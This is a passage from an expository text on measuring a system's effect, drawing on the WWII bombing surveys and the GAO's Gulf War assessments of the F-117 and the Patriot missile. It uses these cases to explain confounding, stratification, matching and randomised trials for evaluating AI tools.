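Between the second period and the third, the tonnage grew 3.5 times and the shortfall almost 8 times. Harrison and Voth conjecture that Germany had by then run out of civilian production to sacrifice, so further damage fell on weapons. That is plausible, but the bombers had also put more of their effort into railways and canals, and Germany was losing on the ground. The table alone cannot separate these explanations. Another weakness of the British method is that plants rarely produce all they could. If a plant ran below capacity because skilled workers had gone to the army, the method would attribute that loss to the bombing too.

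The American estimate for aircraft has the same problem. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft division compared the industry's potential with its record and concluded that bombing had reduced German production by some 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. Germany reported producing 53,000 in those months, so the estimated loss is about 25% of potential output (18,000 / 71,000). But the division wrote that how much higher production would have risen was "only a matter for conjecture", and it deliberately left the vertical scale off its chart of capacity and output, so the 18,000 is best read as an informed guess. The division also admitted that Germany might have lacked the fuel and pilots to use the extra aircraft.

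### Ball bearings, aircraft, oil and railways

The Survey's studies of single industries are more reliable, because its staff could compare the dates of raids with plant records. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. American bombers attacked them on 17 August 1943, and by September their output was 35% of its earlier level. The bombers attacked again on 14 October, lost 62 of 228 aircraft, and did not return for four months. During that pause the Germans gave one official unlimited priority in obtaining men and materials, moved production to other sites, redesigned equipment to need fewer scarce bearings, and drew on large stocks. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had a measurable effect on essential war production.

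The raids thus had a large direct effect but no visible effect on the final outcome. Ball bearings may still have been a sensible target, because the evidence concerns a few raids with a long break between them, and steady attacks might have used up the stocks.

In the last week of February 1944 the bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, accepted more aircraft in March than in January, although German officials thought the February raids had halved planned output for about two and a half months, according to Engineering and Science Monthly. Immediately after the attacks, Speer's ministry took over production from the Luftwaffe, and a special staff there mobilised idle capacity, simplified the range of models and split the work among small sites.

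It is hard to know whether the bombing contributed to the rise by leading to that reorganisation, or whether the reorganisation was a separate cause. The Survey's summary suggests that the attacks prompted much of the change, but Speer might well have won control of the industry without them.

Measuring aircraft output also missed what may have been the campaign's largest result, the Luftwaffe's loss of effectiveness. Long-range fighters now escorted the bombers, with orders to seek out and engage German fighters. The Allies claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944, and by the spring the Luftwaffe was no longer an effective opponent, even though factories were still producing aircraft in record numbers. The Survey staff reported no clear answer to what had happened to all these aircraft, and said some might have existed only in inflated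 German figures.

The evidence on oil is the most convincing. The synthetic plants, which made fuel mainly from coal, produced 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944, 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The Soviet army's occupation of Romania in August removed another important source of fuel, but cannot explain the fall in output at plants inside Germany. Leuna, the largest plant, stopped after a raid on 12 May and restarted within about ten days. It stopped again after a raid on 28 May and was back at 75% of capacity in early July. Raids on 7 and 20 July stopped it again, and each time it restarted within days. A general decline cannot explain this pattern, and few outside causes would stop a plant on the day of each raid and let it recover in between. Keeping Leuna at an average of 9% of capacity took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs.

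The effect of the fuel shortage on the battlefield is harder to isolate. The shortage reduced the movement of German armoured divisions, but so did combat losses and broken transport.

The Survey called the attack on railways and canals the "decisive blow" to the German economy. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in mid-August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. By then the Allied armies had entered Germany, so bombing wasn't the only cause. Lost territory accounted for 490,000 tons of the 1,570,000-ton fall in monthly steel output in Germany and the occupied countries between July and December 1944. Bombing could have caused at most the other 1,080,000 tons, so crediting it with the whole fall would overstate its effect by at least 45%.

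To deal with this problem, the British team compared railway districts. Loadings dropped in the 23 districts that came under heavy air attack and held up in the 8 that did not, and war production fell a month or two after the loadings did. The comparison is good but imperfect evidence that bombing damaged the railways. The attacked districts included Essen, in the west, and the spared ones included Oppeln, in the far east, so some of the gap may reflect distance from the Allied advance. That advance is a confounder because the bombers also stepped up their attacks as the Allies secured France.

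### The claim about Japan

President Truman extended the Survey to Japan on 15 August 1945, and its staff could again use undamaged factories as a comparison group. In a sample of plants in 39 cities, output had fallen by July 1945 to 27% of its 1944 peak at directly damaged plants, 54% at undamaged ones, and 35% overall. The Survey took the 19-point difference between 54% and 35% as a conservative measure of the production lost to air attack.

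The other 46 points came mainly from other causes, above all the Allied blockade. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have left war production 40–50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Many bombs fell on plants that were about to stop anyway, such as refineries with no oil and steel mills short of ore.

The staff then went much further and concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war or any plan to invade. This claim can't be tested against a comparison group, because there is no case in which Japan fought the same war without them.

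They offered three kinds of evidence. The economy was collapsing, and by the summer of 1945 the average Japanese was eating about 1,680 calories a day. Civilians were losing hope. In interviews after the war, 2% recalled believing in June 1944 that Japan could not win, 46% recalled believing it in June 1945, and 68% on the eve of surrender. Most important, leading politicians had been looking for a way to end the war since 1944. On 20 June 1945 the Emperor told the Supreme War Direction Council, the inner cabinet, that it needed a plan to end the war at once, and he privately instructed Prince Konoye, his intended envoy to Moscow, to secure peace at any price.

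The Survey's own account of August 1945 fits its conclusion badly. The council's six members split three to three over unconditional surrender and stayed split after the destruction of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. The Prime Minister broke the deadlock by using the fear of more atomic bombs to bring the Emperor into the discussion. He would have needed some other emergency to do this without the bombs, and Japan's leaders could have kept hoping that Moscow would negotiate a peace for them if the Soviet Union had not attacked.

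Robert Newman, an American scholar who had fought in the war, argued in a 1995 article that the Survey's interviews did not support its conclusion. Leaders interviewed by the staff had expected the fighting to continue. Konoye, for example, thought the war would probably have lasted all year without the atomic bomb. Some of the staff may also have made up their minds before they saw Japan. In June 1945, representatives of the Survey told American commanders that blockade and bombing could force a surrender without an invasion.

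The Survey's claim still has some support. It was about November and December, so it could be true even if Japan was not ready to surrender in early August. The pressure would have kept growing. American bombers dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July and were due to reach 115,000 tons a month, and they had barely begun to attack the railways that carried Japan's coal and food. The Emperor already wanted peace, so a famine or a railway shutdown might have given the Prime Minister a chance to end the war.

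These arguments make surrender without an invasion plausible, but they don't justify the word "certainly" or the dates, which depend on a guess about how long six men would have stayed deadlocked. The same report says there is "little point" in trying to credit the surrender precisely to any one cause.

### Who chose the questions

Gentile (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, argues that the Survey was never in a position to be impartial. American airmen knew in 1944 that they would campaign after the war for an air force independent of the army. A civilian-led evaluation could supply their evidence, so they took steps to shape its questions. The Survey also accepted the airmen's doctrine that bombers should destroy the vital parts of an enemy's war economy, so its analysts considered German morale important only as far as it affected production. David MacIsaac's 1976 history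 had accepted the Survey as objective because civilians headed it.

The research on morale shows how the question a study asks can limit what it finds. The Survey found that bombing made Germans miserable and distrustful of their leaders, but that most went on working. Much later, Adena and colleagues, whose work Harrison and Voth describe, instead searched court records for resistance to the regime. Among towns bombed at least once, resistance began in 17.6% of the months with bombing and 7.6% of the months without.

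The report on Germany also considered better targets, such as power stations, but not whether fewer bombers and more of something else would have served the Allies better. That comparison mattered because Britain was spending 40–50% of its war production on its air forces and the United States 35%. It matters in the same way for a manager who could have hired more staff for the price of an AI assistant. The aircraft division said that a successful attack must make the enemy lose many more hours of work than the attacker spends on it. In its summary it declared that the attacks had been worthwhile, without comparing the two totals.

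Some of the evaluators had a personal stake too. After his work in Germany, Nitze recommended bombing Japan's transport and power systems, while other planners preferred burning its cities. The report on Japan, of which he was a vice-chairman, later concluded that a well-planned attack on the railways would have been more efficient than destroying cities and factories one by one. That may be right, but his own plan was among those being judged. Zuckerman's British unit credited the transport campaign he had supported with finally breaking German war production. The American team reached the same conclusion without him, which makes that finding easier to trust.

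Galbraith thought the Survey's evidence was much less flattering to the air force than its supporters believed. He wrote that the air force saw the findings on ball bearings and aircraft as hostile to its mission, and that people ignored those findings after an "acrimonious" argument over publication. In an article for Outlook India, he called the bombing of German industry, transport and cities "gravely disappointing".

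Galbraith's account partly answers Gentile, since a survey that served only the air force would probably not have published such results. But it understates the effects of bombing on transport and oil, which the Survey's plant and railway records show were large. Harrison and Voth's figures support Galbraith up to the summer of 1944, by which time bombing had reduced war production by no more than a few percentage points, but contradict him after that.

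Readers have quoted the surveys selectively. Gentile describes how air force and navy officers both quoted the reports in their quarrels before Congress. In 2009, Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the US Air Force, reprinted the summary report on Germany under the headline *Airpower Was Decisive*. The summary does call air power decisive in Western Europe, but it also explains that the Allies had planned to win through the advance of ground armies.

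### What to copy and what to avoid

The most useful practice to copy from the bombing surveys is the search for records that the people being evaluated did not prepare for the evaluation. A company that wants to know whether its AI assistant helps customers should look beyond the supplier's dashboard to records of complaints, refunds and repeat calls. It should collect these records while they still exist and check what managers say in interviews against them.

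An evaluator should also estimate the counterfactual by more than one method, as the bombing surveys did. The American and British figures for 1944 differ by a factor of two, and that difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than either figure alone. Readers can see it only because both teams published their numbers and explained their methods.

People who doubt the system's value should help write the evaluation's questions before the results arrive, because putting outsiders in charge is not enough if the department that bought the system writes them. One question should be what else the money could have bought. Anyone who recommended the system, or a rival to it, can give evidence but should not write the conclusions. When a conclusion depends on a single event that nobody can rerun, the evaluator should give a range and say which assumption would change it if wrong. The Survey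 did not do this when it gave dates by which Japan would have surrendered.

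## Comparing like with like: the Gulf War assessments

Commanders send a new weapon where they expect it to do best, or where they won't risk sending anything else, so its record reflects their choices as well as its quality. The 1991 bombing of Iraq is a good case to study because old and new American aircraft attacked many of the same targets, and investigators later tried to work out what each type had contributed.

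The most celebrated aircraft of Operation Desert Storm's 43-day air campaign was the F-117, whose stealth design makes it hard for radar to detect. The Pentagon told Congress that 80% of the F-117's laser-guided bombs had hit their targets, and Lockheed, the manufacturer, called this accuracy unprecedented. A 1993 Pentagon review cited the performance of such weapons in Iraq when it recommended what to buy next.

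The Air Force set up the Gulf War Air Power Survey under Eliot Cohen. The survey built a database of the attacks and published volumes such as *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). Members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for them, to check the claims made by the Pentagon and the manufacturers. GAO issued a summary in 1996, and its *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) made most of the classified analysis public.

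### Joining two sets of records

GAO had to connect what the aircraft did with what happened to each target. The Survey's database listed attacks on 862 strategic targets, such as power stations, bridges and command posts. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed the damage to 432 targets during the war, and GAO could match 357 of these to attack data, or 41% of the 862. DIA assessed the targets that commanders asked about, so the 357 may not resemble the rest.

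GAO counted a target as a success if the agency's last report said that the attackers had met their objective and need not return. It counted everything else as "not fully successful", including targets with too little evidence to judge. By this standard, 190 of the 357 targets (53%) were successes. The next table gives the results for seven types of American aircraft.

| Aircraft | Successes | Not fully successful | Share of successes |
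|---|---|---|---|
| F-111F | 41 | 13 | 76% |
| F-16 | 67 | 45 | 60% |
| F-117 | 122 | 87 | 58% |
| A-6E | 37 | 34 | 52% |
| F-15E | 28 | 29 | 49% |
| F/A-18 | 36 | 47 | 43% |
| B-52 | 25 | 35 | 42% |

The F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, comes out far ahead. But the table can't be used to rank the aircraft, because several types often attacked a target before anyone checked the damage. If B-52s bombed an airfield on Monday, F-117s bombed it on Tuesday and a satellite photographed the wreckage on Wednesday, both types were credited with a success, even if one had missed. The aircraft in the table, British Tornados and Tomahawk cruise missiles were credited with 395 successes in total on only 190 successful targets, so each of those targets was counted about twice on average.

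The aircraft also had different jobs. The F-15E succeeded against 8 of the 9 bridges and other transport targets it attacked, but only 3 of 15 targets linked to Iraq's Scud missiles. Its overall 49% depends heavily on how much of the Scud work the planners gave it. Comparing aircraft within one kind of target also changes their order. Against transport targets the F-117 took part in 21 successes out of 25 (84%) and the F-111F in 11 out of 14 (79%), so the F-111F's 18-point lead disappears. (One more success would have put the F-111F back in front, at 86%.)

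### Why the failures received more bombs

Targets that GAO rated as successes received an average of 55 tons of bombs, and the others received 63. GAO pointed out that this is more likely because aircraft went back to targets that the first attacks had not damaged enough than because extra bombs reduced the chance of success. Planners also kept a target on the list if they did not know its condition.

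In an invented example, an air force attacks 100 identical targets, and each attack has a 50% chance of destroying its target. The first round destroys 50, and a second round against the other 50 destroys 25. The 75 destroyed targets received 50 + (2 × 25) = 100 attacks, or about 1.3 each, while the 25 surviving targets received 2 each. The surviving targets received more attacks on average, even though every attack improved the odds of destroying its target.

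The same thing can happen at a helpdesk. If staff ask the AI assistant again whenever its first answer fails, the requests with the most AI use will have the worst results. The manager should compare requests by whether staff used the AI at the start, because staff made that choice before they knew how the request was going.

Restrikes also complicated a dispute about laser-guided bombs. Texas Instruments had advertised its guidance system with the slogan "one target, one bomb". GAO found that aircraft had dropped at least two bombs, and four on average, on each of 20 targets with a single aiming point. The Pentagon replied that most of these were bunkers, shelters or bridges, which typically need more than one bomb even after a direct hit. The Air Force Association, which supports the service, argued in *GAO Launches a Dud* (Air Force Magazine, 1996) that the first bomb had probably been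 enough in many cases and that planners had used the next one as insurance.

Planners can send more bombs than a target requires, so the number dropped can overstate the number needed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven bombs hit one bunker. Aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done the necessary damage, but the planners did not have or did not understand this information, and aircraft returned twice to drop three more. The slogan was therefore wrong by a factor of four for that bunker, but counting the bombs dropped would suggest a factor of seven.

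### The same targets, then the same bombs

GAO then narrowed the comparison to more similar cases. Only the F-117 and the F-111F had complete enough records, and there were 49 targets that both had attacked with guided weapons. For 22 of these, GAO could also limit the comparison to strikes with the same two types of laser-guided bomb.

| Comparison | Aircraft | Strikes | Bombs per strike | Strikes reported as hits |
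|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 shared targets | F-117 | 456 | 1.1 | 80% |
| 49 shared targets | F-111F | 422 | 2.1 | 85% |
| 22 shared targets, same bomb types | F-117 | 212 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 22 shared targets, same bomb types | F-111F | 130 | 2.2 | 95% |

The Air Force had argued that stealth made bombing more accurate, because an F-117 pilot need not dodge enemy fire and can hold the laser steady on the target. The table seems to refute this. But the F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike, and its wing recorded a hit if at least one of them struck the target. Let p be the chance that a single bomb hits, and suppose that the two bombs hit or miss independently. Then:

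1 − (1 − p)² = 0.85, so (1 − p)² = 0.15 and p = 0.61

An accuracy of 61% per bomb would be enough to produce the F-111F's 85% per strike. The F-117 usually dropped a single bomb, so its accuracy per bomb cannot have been far below its 80% per strike. On the 22 targets, the same calculation gives the F-111F about 78% per bomb, roughly equal to the F-117's 79% per strike. The F-111F could therefore have had a 16-point lead per strike on those targets without being more accurate per bomb.

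Bombs from the same aircraft probably didn't hit or miss independently, because they shared a crew, a laser and the same patch of cloud. If they always hit or missed together, the extra bomb would add nothing and the F-111F's accuracy would be 85% per bomb. Its true accuracy per bomb on the 49 targets was probably between 61% and 85%. That range includes the F-117's result, so we can't tell from the published numbers which aircraft aimed better.

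Whether to correct for the number of bombs depends on the question. A planner deciding which aircraft to send needs the rate per strike, because the F-111F typically carried four guided bombs and the F-117 could carry only two. Testing whether stealth improves aim requires the rate per bomb. The number of bombs is a mediator, like the speed of the AI assistant that answered more requests within the hour.

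Even when the two aircraft struck the same target, they may have aimed at different points on it, and GAO noted that the defences could have changed between strikes. GAO also warned that the results apply only to targets that both aircraft attacked, which excludes the F-117's attacks on hardened bunkers in Baghdad and the F-111F's attacks on tanks.

### What counted as a hit

The Air Force wing that flew the F-117 reported 1,677 hits. GAO found that 535 of them (32%) lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records. In 96 cases there was no video, and the wing counted one bomb as a hit despite the remark "Hit on wrong bunker". In peacetime training, the same wing had counted any bomb without video as a miss. During the war it accepted the pilot's word, while Air Force analysts credited pilots of the A-10, a low-cost attack aircraft, with only one tank for every three they claimed.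 Comparing the two aircraft on similar targets would not correct for this difference in how their hits were counted.

GAO concluded that between 55% and 80% of the F-117's bombs had hit. It also found that the aircraft dropped nothing on 25% of planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore between 0.75 × 0.55 = 41% and 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. The figure for the clinic with the diagnostic tool fell similarly, from 85% of the cases on which staff used it to 73% of all cases.

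The Pentagon accepted that GAO had corrected "exaggerated information". It added that even two hits for every five bombs was a "quantum leap" that aircraft without guided weapons could not repeatedly match. That is probably right, but the comparison supports guided bombs in general, which the F-111F also dropped.

### Why Iraq never hit an F-117

The F-117 flew 1,788 strikes without loss or damage, and the Air Force gave stealth much of the credit. Across all the attack aircraft that GAO reviewed, Iraq shot down or damaged 1.7 aircraft per 1,000 strikes. At that rate, an ordinary aircraft flying 1,788 strikes would be expected to take about 3 hits (1,788 × 0.0017) and would have only about a 5% chance of taking none (0.9983^1,788). GAO mistakenly calculated that it would most likely have taken none.

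GAO's better argument was about the conditions in which the F-117 flew. Guns and portable heat-seeking missiles caused 71% of all the coalition's losses and damage. Crews mostly aimed both by eye, so these weapons worked best by day and against low-flying aircraft. The F-117 flew only at night and at medium altitude. Iraq hit 44 aircraft in daylight, out of 61 hit at a known time of day. Of the 32 Air Force aircraft hit at a known altitude, 21 were at or below 12,000 feet. The F-16, the A-10 and the F-111F each flew at least as many night strikes as the F-117. Iraq shot none of them down at night, and damaged no F-16 or A-10 at night.

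The F-117's perfect record is therefore weak evidence that stealth helped, but it doesn't show that stealth was useless. When two groups both have zero losses, we can't tell from their records which faced less danger. The F-117 took no hits in 1,788 strikes, so its true risk could have been anywhere from zero to about 1.7 per 1,000, the average for all the aircraft.

The F-117 may also have gone to more dangerous places. The Air Force said it was the only aircraft planners would risk over downtown Baghdad. GAO replied that planners had assigned 96 F-16s there on the third day. Weather stopped many of them, but a large daylight raid went ahead, and Iraq shot down two of its F-16s. After that, planners sent only F-117s downtown.

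The planners' decision left almost no ordinary aircraft over the city centre at night to compare with the F-117. GAO used the wider Baghdad area instead, where ordinary aircraft attacked at night with few or no casualties. This comparison is reasonable only if the outskirts were as dangerous as the centre. As evidence that they were, GAO relied on a map of Iraq's radar-guided missile sites, most of which were in the outlying districts.

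### Ten days at the nuclear research centre

The Air Force's favourite story about stealth was about the nuclear research centre outside Baghdad. On the third day of the war, 56 F-16s attacked it in daylight with unguided bombs and did very little damage. General Buster Glosson, who had planned the campaign, told Congress that four nights later a small group of F-117 stealth aircraft destroyed three of the centre's four reactors.

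GAO looked up every attack on the site. F-117s bombed it on ten days, from day 2 to day 38, with 59 aircraft and 84 bombs. F-16s bombed it on three days with 77 aircraft and 170 bombs, and F-111Fs attacked it once. After the famous strike, which GAO dated to day 6, F-117s returned on seven days with 48 aircraft and dropped 66 bombs. In its last assessment, on day 42, the Defense Intelligence Agency described the centre as severely degraded but still recommended attacks on four points if the aim was to eliminate it.

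Glosson's version compared one bad day for the F-16 with one good day for the F-117. The F-16s also flew by day with unguided bombs, while the F-117s flew by night with guided ones, so an F-16 with guided bombs at night might have done as well. The F-117s may have destroyed three reactors on day 6, and the later raids may have been aimed at other buildings. But the final state of the site resulted from all the raids that hit it, and the full record does not support crediting it to a single one.

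Vendors of AI systems can make similar comparisons by showing a week in which the old software failed and a week in which the new software succeeded. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the period before looking at the results and counting every attempt within it.

### How far the objections hold

Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Air Force Magazine that GAO had averaged all the strikes between two damage assessments, so an attack on a strongly defended target in the first days counted the same as an attack on an undefended one later. He was right about the success shares in the first table. Defences did weaken, as 31 of the coalition's 86 losses and cases of damage came in the first five days. His objection matters less for the shared targets, where GAO used the wings' records of individual strikes, though it did not match those strikes by date either.

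Air Force Magazine also complained that GAO had criticised the damage assessments and then based its conclusions on them. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the Air Force, because data too poor to show that the F-117 was no better than other aircraft are also too poor to show that it was unprecedented. The objection doesn't undermine GAO's conclusion that the evidence did not justify calling expensive aircraft generally more capable, but it does undermine the Arizona Daily Star's headline, which said that smart weapons had "flunked".

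The magazine added that the F-117 flew 2% of the combat sorties and attacked more than 40% of the strategic targets. Those figures show how much the planners trusted the aircraft, but not what would have happened if they had sent something else.

### Tanks and mobile missiles

Judging the bombing of Iraq's army was harder, because the targets could move or hide. The campaign plan required cutting the effectiveness of Iraqi ground forces around Kuwait by half before the ground offensive, and the Gulf War Air Power Survey found that planners meant to destroy half of the Iraqi tanks and artillery there. The Survey also found that the three armoured divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost considerably less of their equipment than the divisions at the front.

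The CIA estimated tank losses to bombing by studying aerial photographs. It counted a tank as lost to bombing if the tank never moved from its original position to the areas of ground fighting. By this method, aircraft destroyed 1,135 of the 2,665 tanks in 12 divisions, or 43%. The average was 48% in the nine regular divisions and 21% in the three Republican Guard divisions.

The method also credits the bombers with tanks that had broken down or that their crews had deserted. Prisoners reported widespread desertion before the bombing began, and the frontline units were the worst supplied. Some of the gap between 48% and 21% may therefore reflect the state of the units before the bombing.

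US Army specialists examined 163 tanks that Iraq had left behind and found that its soldiers had abandoned or blown up 78 of them. The other 85 showed 145 hits, of which only 28 came from the air. The specialists examined whichever tanks they could find, so their sample may not represent Iraq's other tanks.

The results of the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers were even less certain. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, quotes the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which called the effort "undoubtedly the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign". The Survey found no confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence of one either, and Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports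 that many supposed launchers were fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

The hunt could still have worked by forcing the launch crews to hide. An Air Force document on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website, credits the hunt with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. The Survey also credited it with suppressing launches. But both periods fall within the same campaign and there is no comparison group, so the fall could have had other causes, such as an Iraqi decision to save missiles. In the last week of the war, the rate rose again to about three a day.

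GAO objected that the number of launches on a given day showed no consistent relationship to the number of sorties planned against them. But the hunt could have reduced launches without producing one. If commanders sent more aircraft after days with many launches, sorties would have risen with launches even while suppressing them, and the two effects could have cancelled out in the data. The evidence is too weak to establish whether the hunt reduced the launches.

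### The Patriot and the Scuds that broke up alone

The US Army used the Patriot, an air defence missile built by Raytheon, against Scuds in Saudi Arabia and Israel. On 15 February 1991 President Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). That is a success rate of 98%.

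Official figures then fell from 100% during the war to 96%, 80% and 70% after it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. In April 1992 the Army said it had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed 25% of the warheads they engaged. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed that claim and found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9% of engagements. The evidence for the other 16% was weaker, such as radar data showing that the missiles had come close.

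The early figures were high partly because of how the system recorded success. A Patriot explodes near its target without touching it, and the system's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near where the target should have been. The fuse could set off the missile at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a warhead. Iraq's Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, so at least 45% of the 158 Patriots flew at debris or false targets.

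The Army also treated the absence of damage on the ground as evidence of a kill. Some units had not searched for damage, and one engineer had done the main survey in Saudi Arabia, often visiting sites after others had filled in the craters. Even a perfect search would not have shown whether a Patriot had destroyed a Scud, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds or burned only partly. If the Army had fired a Patriot at one of them, it would have cited the dud as evidence of a kill.

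The Scuds that nobody engaged therefore provide a starting point for comparison. Suppose Patriots engage 50 Scuds and 25 of the warheads fail to explode, an apparent success rate of 50%. If 8 of 20 unengaged Scuds (40%) also fail to explode, then about 20 of the 50 engaged warheads would have failed anyway, and the Patriots' effect is 5 warheads, or 10 percentage points. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a Scud falling on empty desert is more likely to go unengaged and may be less likely to explode on soft sand.

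Supporters of the Patriot also made a counterfactual argument. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, told the committee that a Scud carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so the lack of catastrophic damage in the cities must mean that something was stopping the warheads. Peter Zimmerman, an analyst who had worked with Raytheon, thought this showed modest success in Israel, but he told The Christian Science Monitor that the survey of Saudi Arabia was too incomplete for a similar argument. The inference that something stopped the warheads is sound, but the cause could have been the Scuds' own defects. Raytheon also pointed out that Israel had stayed out of the war, but that final outcome has many possible causes and could have followed even if the Patriots had missed every warhead.

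The best-known critic, Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 24 clear misses in 31 attempts visible on television footage and saw no sign that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected this evidence too. Television cameras record 30 frames a second, and the experts GAO consulted said that a Patriot's position relative to its target could change by up to 70 metres between frames. A single camera also cannot measure how far apart two objects are. Postol answered that the typical miss was 600 metres, much too large for the frame rate to explain. But he calculated his distances from assumed speeds and an estimated fireball size, so they were uncertain as well.

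The 9% corresponds to about four of the 47 engagements, those with good evidence that the warhead was destroyed. The true number may be higher, but nobody can now say by how much because the Army had fitted no data recorders to the batteries. The evidence does rule out treating the President's figure of 41 interceptions as a measurement.

### Matching and stratification

GAO used two methods that work for any system whose users chose where to apply it. Stratification means comparing the systems within groups of similar cases, such as transport targets or Scud targets, and then averaging the differences. It also removed the 24-point gap in the helpdesk example. Matching means pairing each case that got the new system with one or more similar cases that did not, as GAO did with the 49 shared targets. When there are many confounders, analysts often use them to estimate how likely each case was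 to get the new system, then match cases with similar probabilities.

Both methods need overlap, which means that each kind of case must include some with the system and some without it. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic AI on some routine scans, some difficult scans and every emergency scan. The emergency scans then lack overlap, because none were read without the AI.

| Kind of scan | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Difference |
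|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 180 of 200 (90%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | +5 points |
| Difficult | 70 of 100 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | +10 points |
| Emergency | 120 of 200 (60%) | none | unknown |
| All scans | 370 of 500 (74%) | 375 of 500 (75%) | −1 point |

Results were better with the AI on both routine and difficult scans, although the totals show no difference. Weighted by the 300 routine and difficult scans read with the AI, its effect is (200 × 5 + 100 × 10) / 300 = 6.7 points. Its effect on the emergency scans can't be calculated, because nobody read any of them without it. If unaided staff would have got all 200 wrong, the AI's effect over its 500 scans is +28 points, and if they would have got them all right, it is −12. The hospital can narrow that range only by assuming something about how staff would have done, or by having them read some emergency scans without the AI.

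The evidence supports a gain of about 7 points on routine and difficult scans, but the effect on emergencies is unknown. The F-117's missions over central Baghdad raise the same problem. Planners sent it there because they thought ordinary aircraft would fare badly, so the missions that mattered most for judging stealth had the least overlap between the F-117 and other aircraft.

Closer matching makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. GAO identified targets that aircraft had attacked with only one type of unguided bomb, which avoided much of the problem of shared credit. Among these targets, counting only the kinds that both aircraft attacked, F-16s destroyed 12 of 23 (52%) and F/A-18s destroyed 3 of 7 (43%). One more success would have raised the F/A-18 to 57%, ahead of the F-16. GAO correctly reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

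Like stratification, matching removes only recorded differences, so it would not have shown whether better crews flew one of the aircraft. It also does not divide credit between causes that strengthen each other, as the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that technology and skill did in this war. Before matching, an evaluator should ask the people who assigned the cases how they chose. If a radiologist sent scans to the AI because "something looked odd", and nobody wrote down what, two scans with identical records may still differ in a way that affects the outcome.

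## Randomising who gets the system

If the hospital had tossed a coin to decide which scans the AI read, a radiologist's feeling that "something looked odd" could not have influenced the choice. The two sets of scans would differ only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded features.

In the notation used earlier, we observe Y(1) for cases with the AI and Y(0) for the others. A coin toss that decides which cases get the AI is unrelated to how a case would turn out with or without it. The average Y(1) among the cases that got the AI is therefore a fair estimate of the average Y(1) of all the cases, and the same holds for Y(0) among the others. The difference between the two averages estimates the AI's average effect.

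Random assignment can still give one group easier cases by chance. In the invented helpdesk whose AI had no effect, the company sent the AI 80 of the 100 easy requests, producing a 24-point gap. If the company picks 100 of the 200 requests at random instead, the AI will usually get between 43 and 57 easy ones. With 57, it would succeed on about 57 × 0.9 + 43 × 0.5 = 72.8 requests and the staff on 67.2, a gap of 5.6 points. With 20,000 requests, the corresponding gap is about 0.6 points. If staff kept sending 80% of the easy requests to the AI, the gap would stay at 24 points however many requests came in. The company can also randomise the easy and hard requests separately, so that each group gets exactly half of each kind.

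### Cases, people, sites or days

Randomising single cases gives the largest number of units, so it can detect small effects cheaply. It suits a system that staff can switch on for one scan and off for the next. Its weakness is that the same people handle cases with and without the system. A radiologist who learns from the AI to check one corner of the image will check it on the unaided scans too, so that part of the AI's effect won't show up in the comparison.

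Randomising people avoids this, because each person works either with the AI or without it throughout. It also suits questions about skills and habits that build up over weeks. But people differ in ability, so the evaluator needs a lot of them. Colleagues also share what they learn.

Randomising whole teams, classrooms or sites keeps most of that sharing inside one group, at a cost in precision. Students in one class have the same teacher, so their scores resemble each other and each extra student adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes. A trial of n students in classes of m gives about as much information as this number of students assigned one by one:

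n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 48 classes of 37 students and an invented ρ of 0.15, that is 1,776 / 6.4, or about 278 students.

Some systems affect everyone at once. When software dispatches a city's ambulances, sending one crew to a patient affects how soon the others can reach the next one. The city can instead randomise time periods, tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to use the software or the old method that day. Engineers call this a switchback design. Some of Monday's effect may carry over into Tuesday, because the ambulances start the day where the previous method left them, so evaluators often discard the first hours after each switch. The design also can't measure slow changes, such as dispatchers forgetting how to work without the software.

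A manager who wants every site to have the system can still randomise the order in which sites get it. If twelve clinics get it one month apart, in an order drawn by lot, the clinics still waiting are the comparison group.

### Leaks between the groups

Interference, the effect of the AI on cases that did not get it, can bias a trial in either direction. If employees with an AI assistant share its templates with colleagues in the control group, the control group improves and the trial understates the effect.

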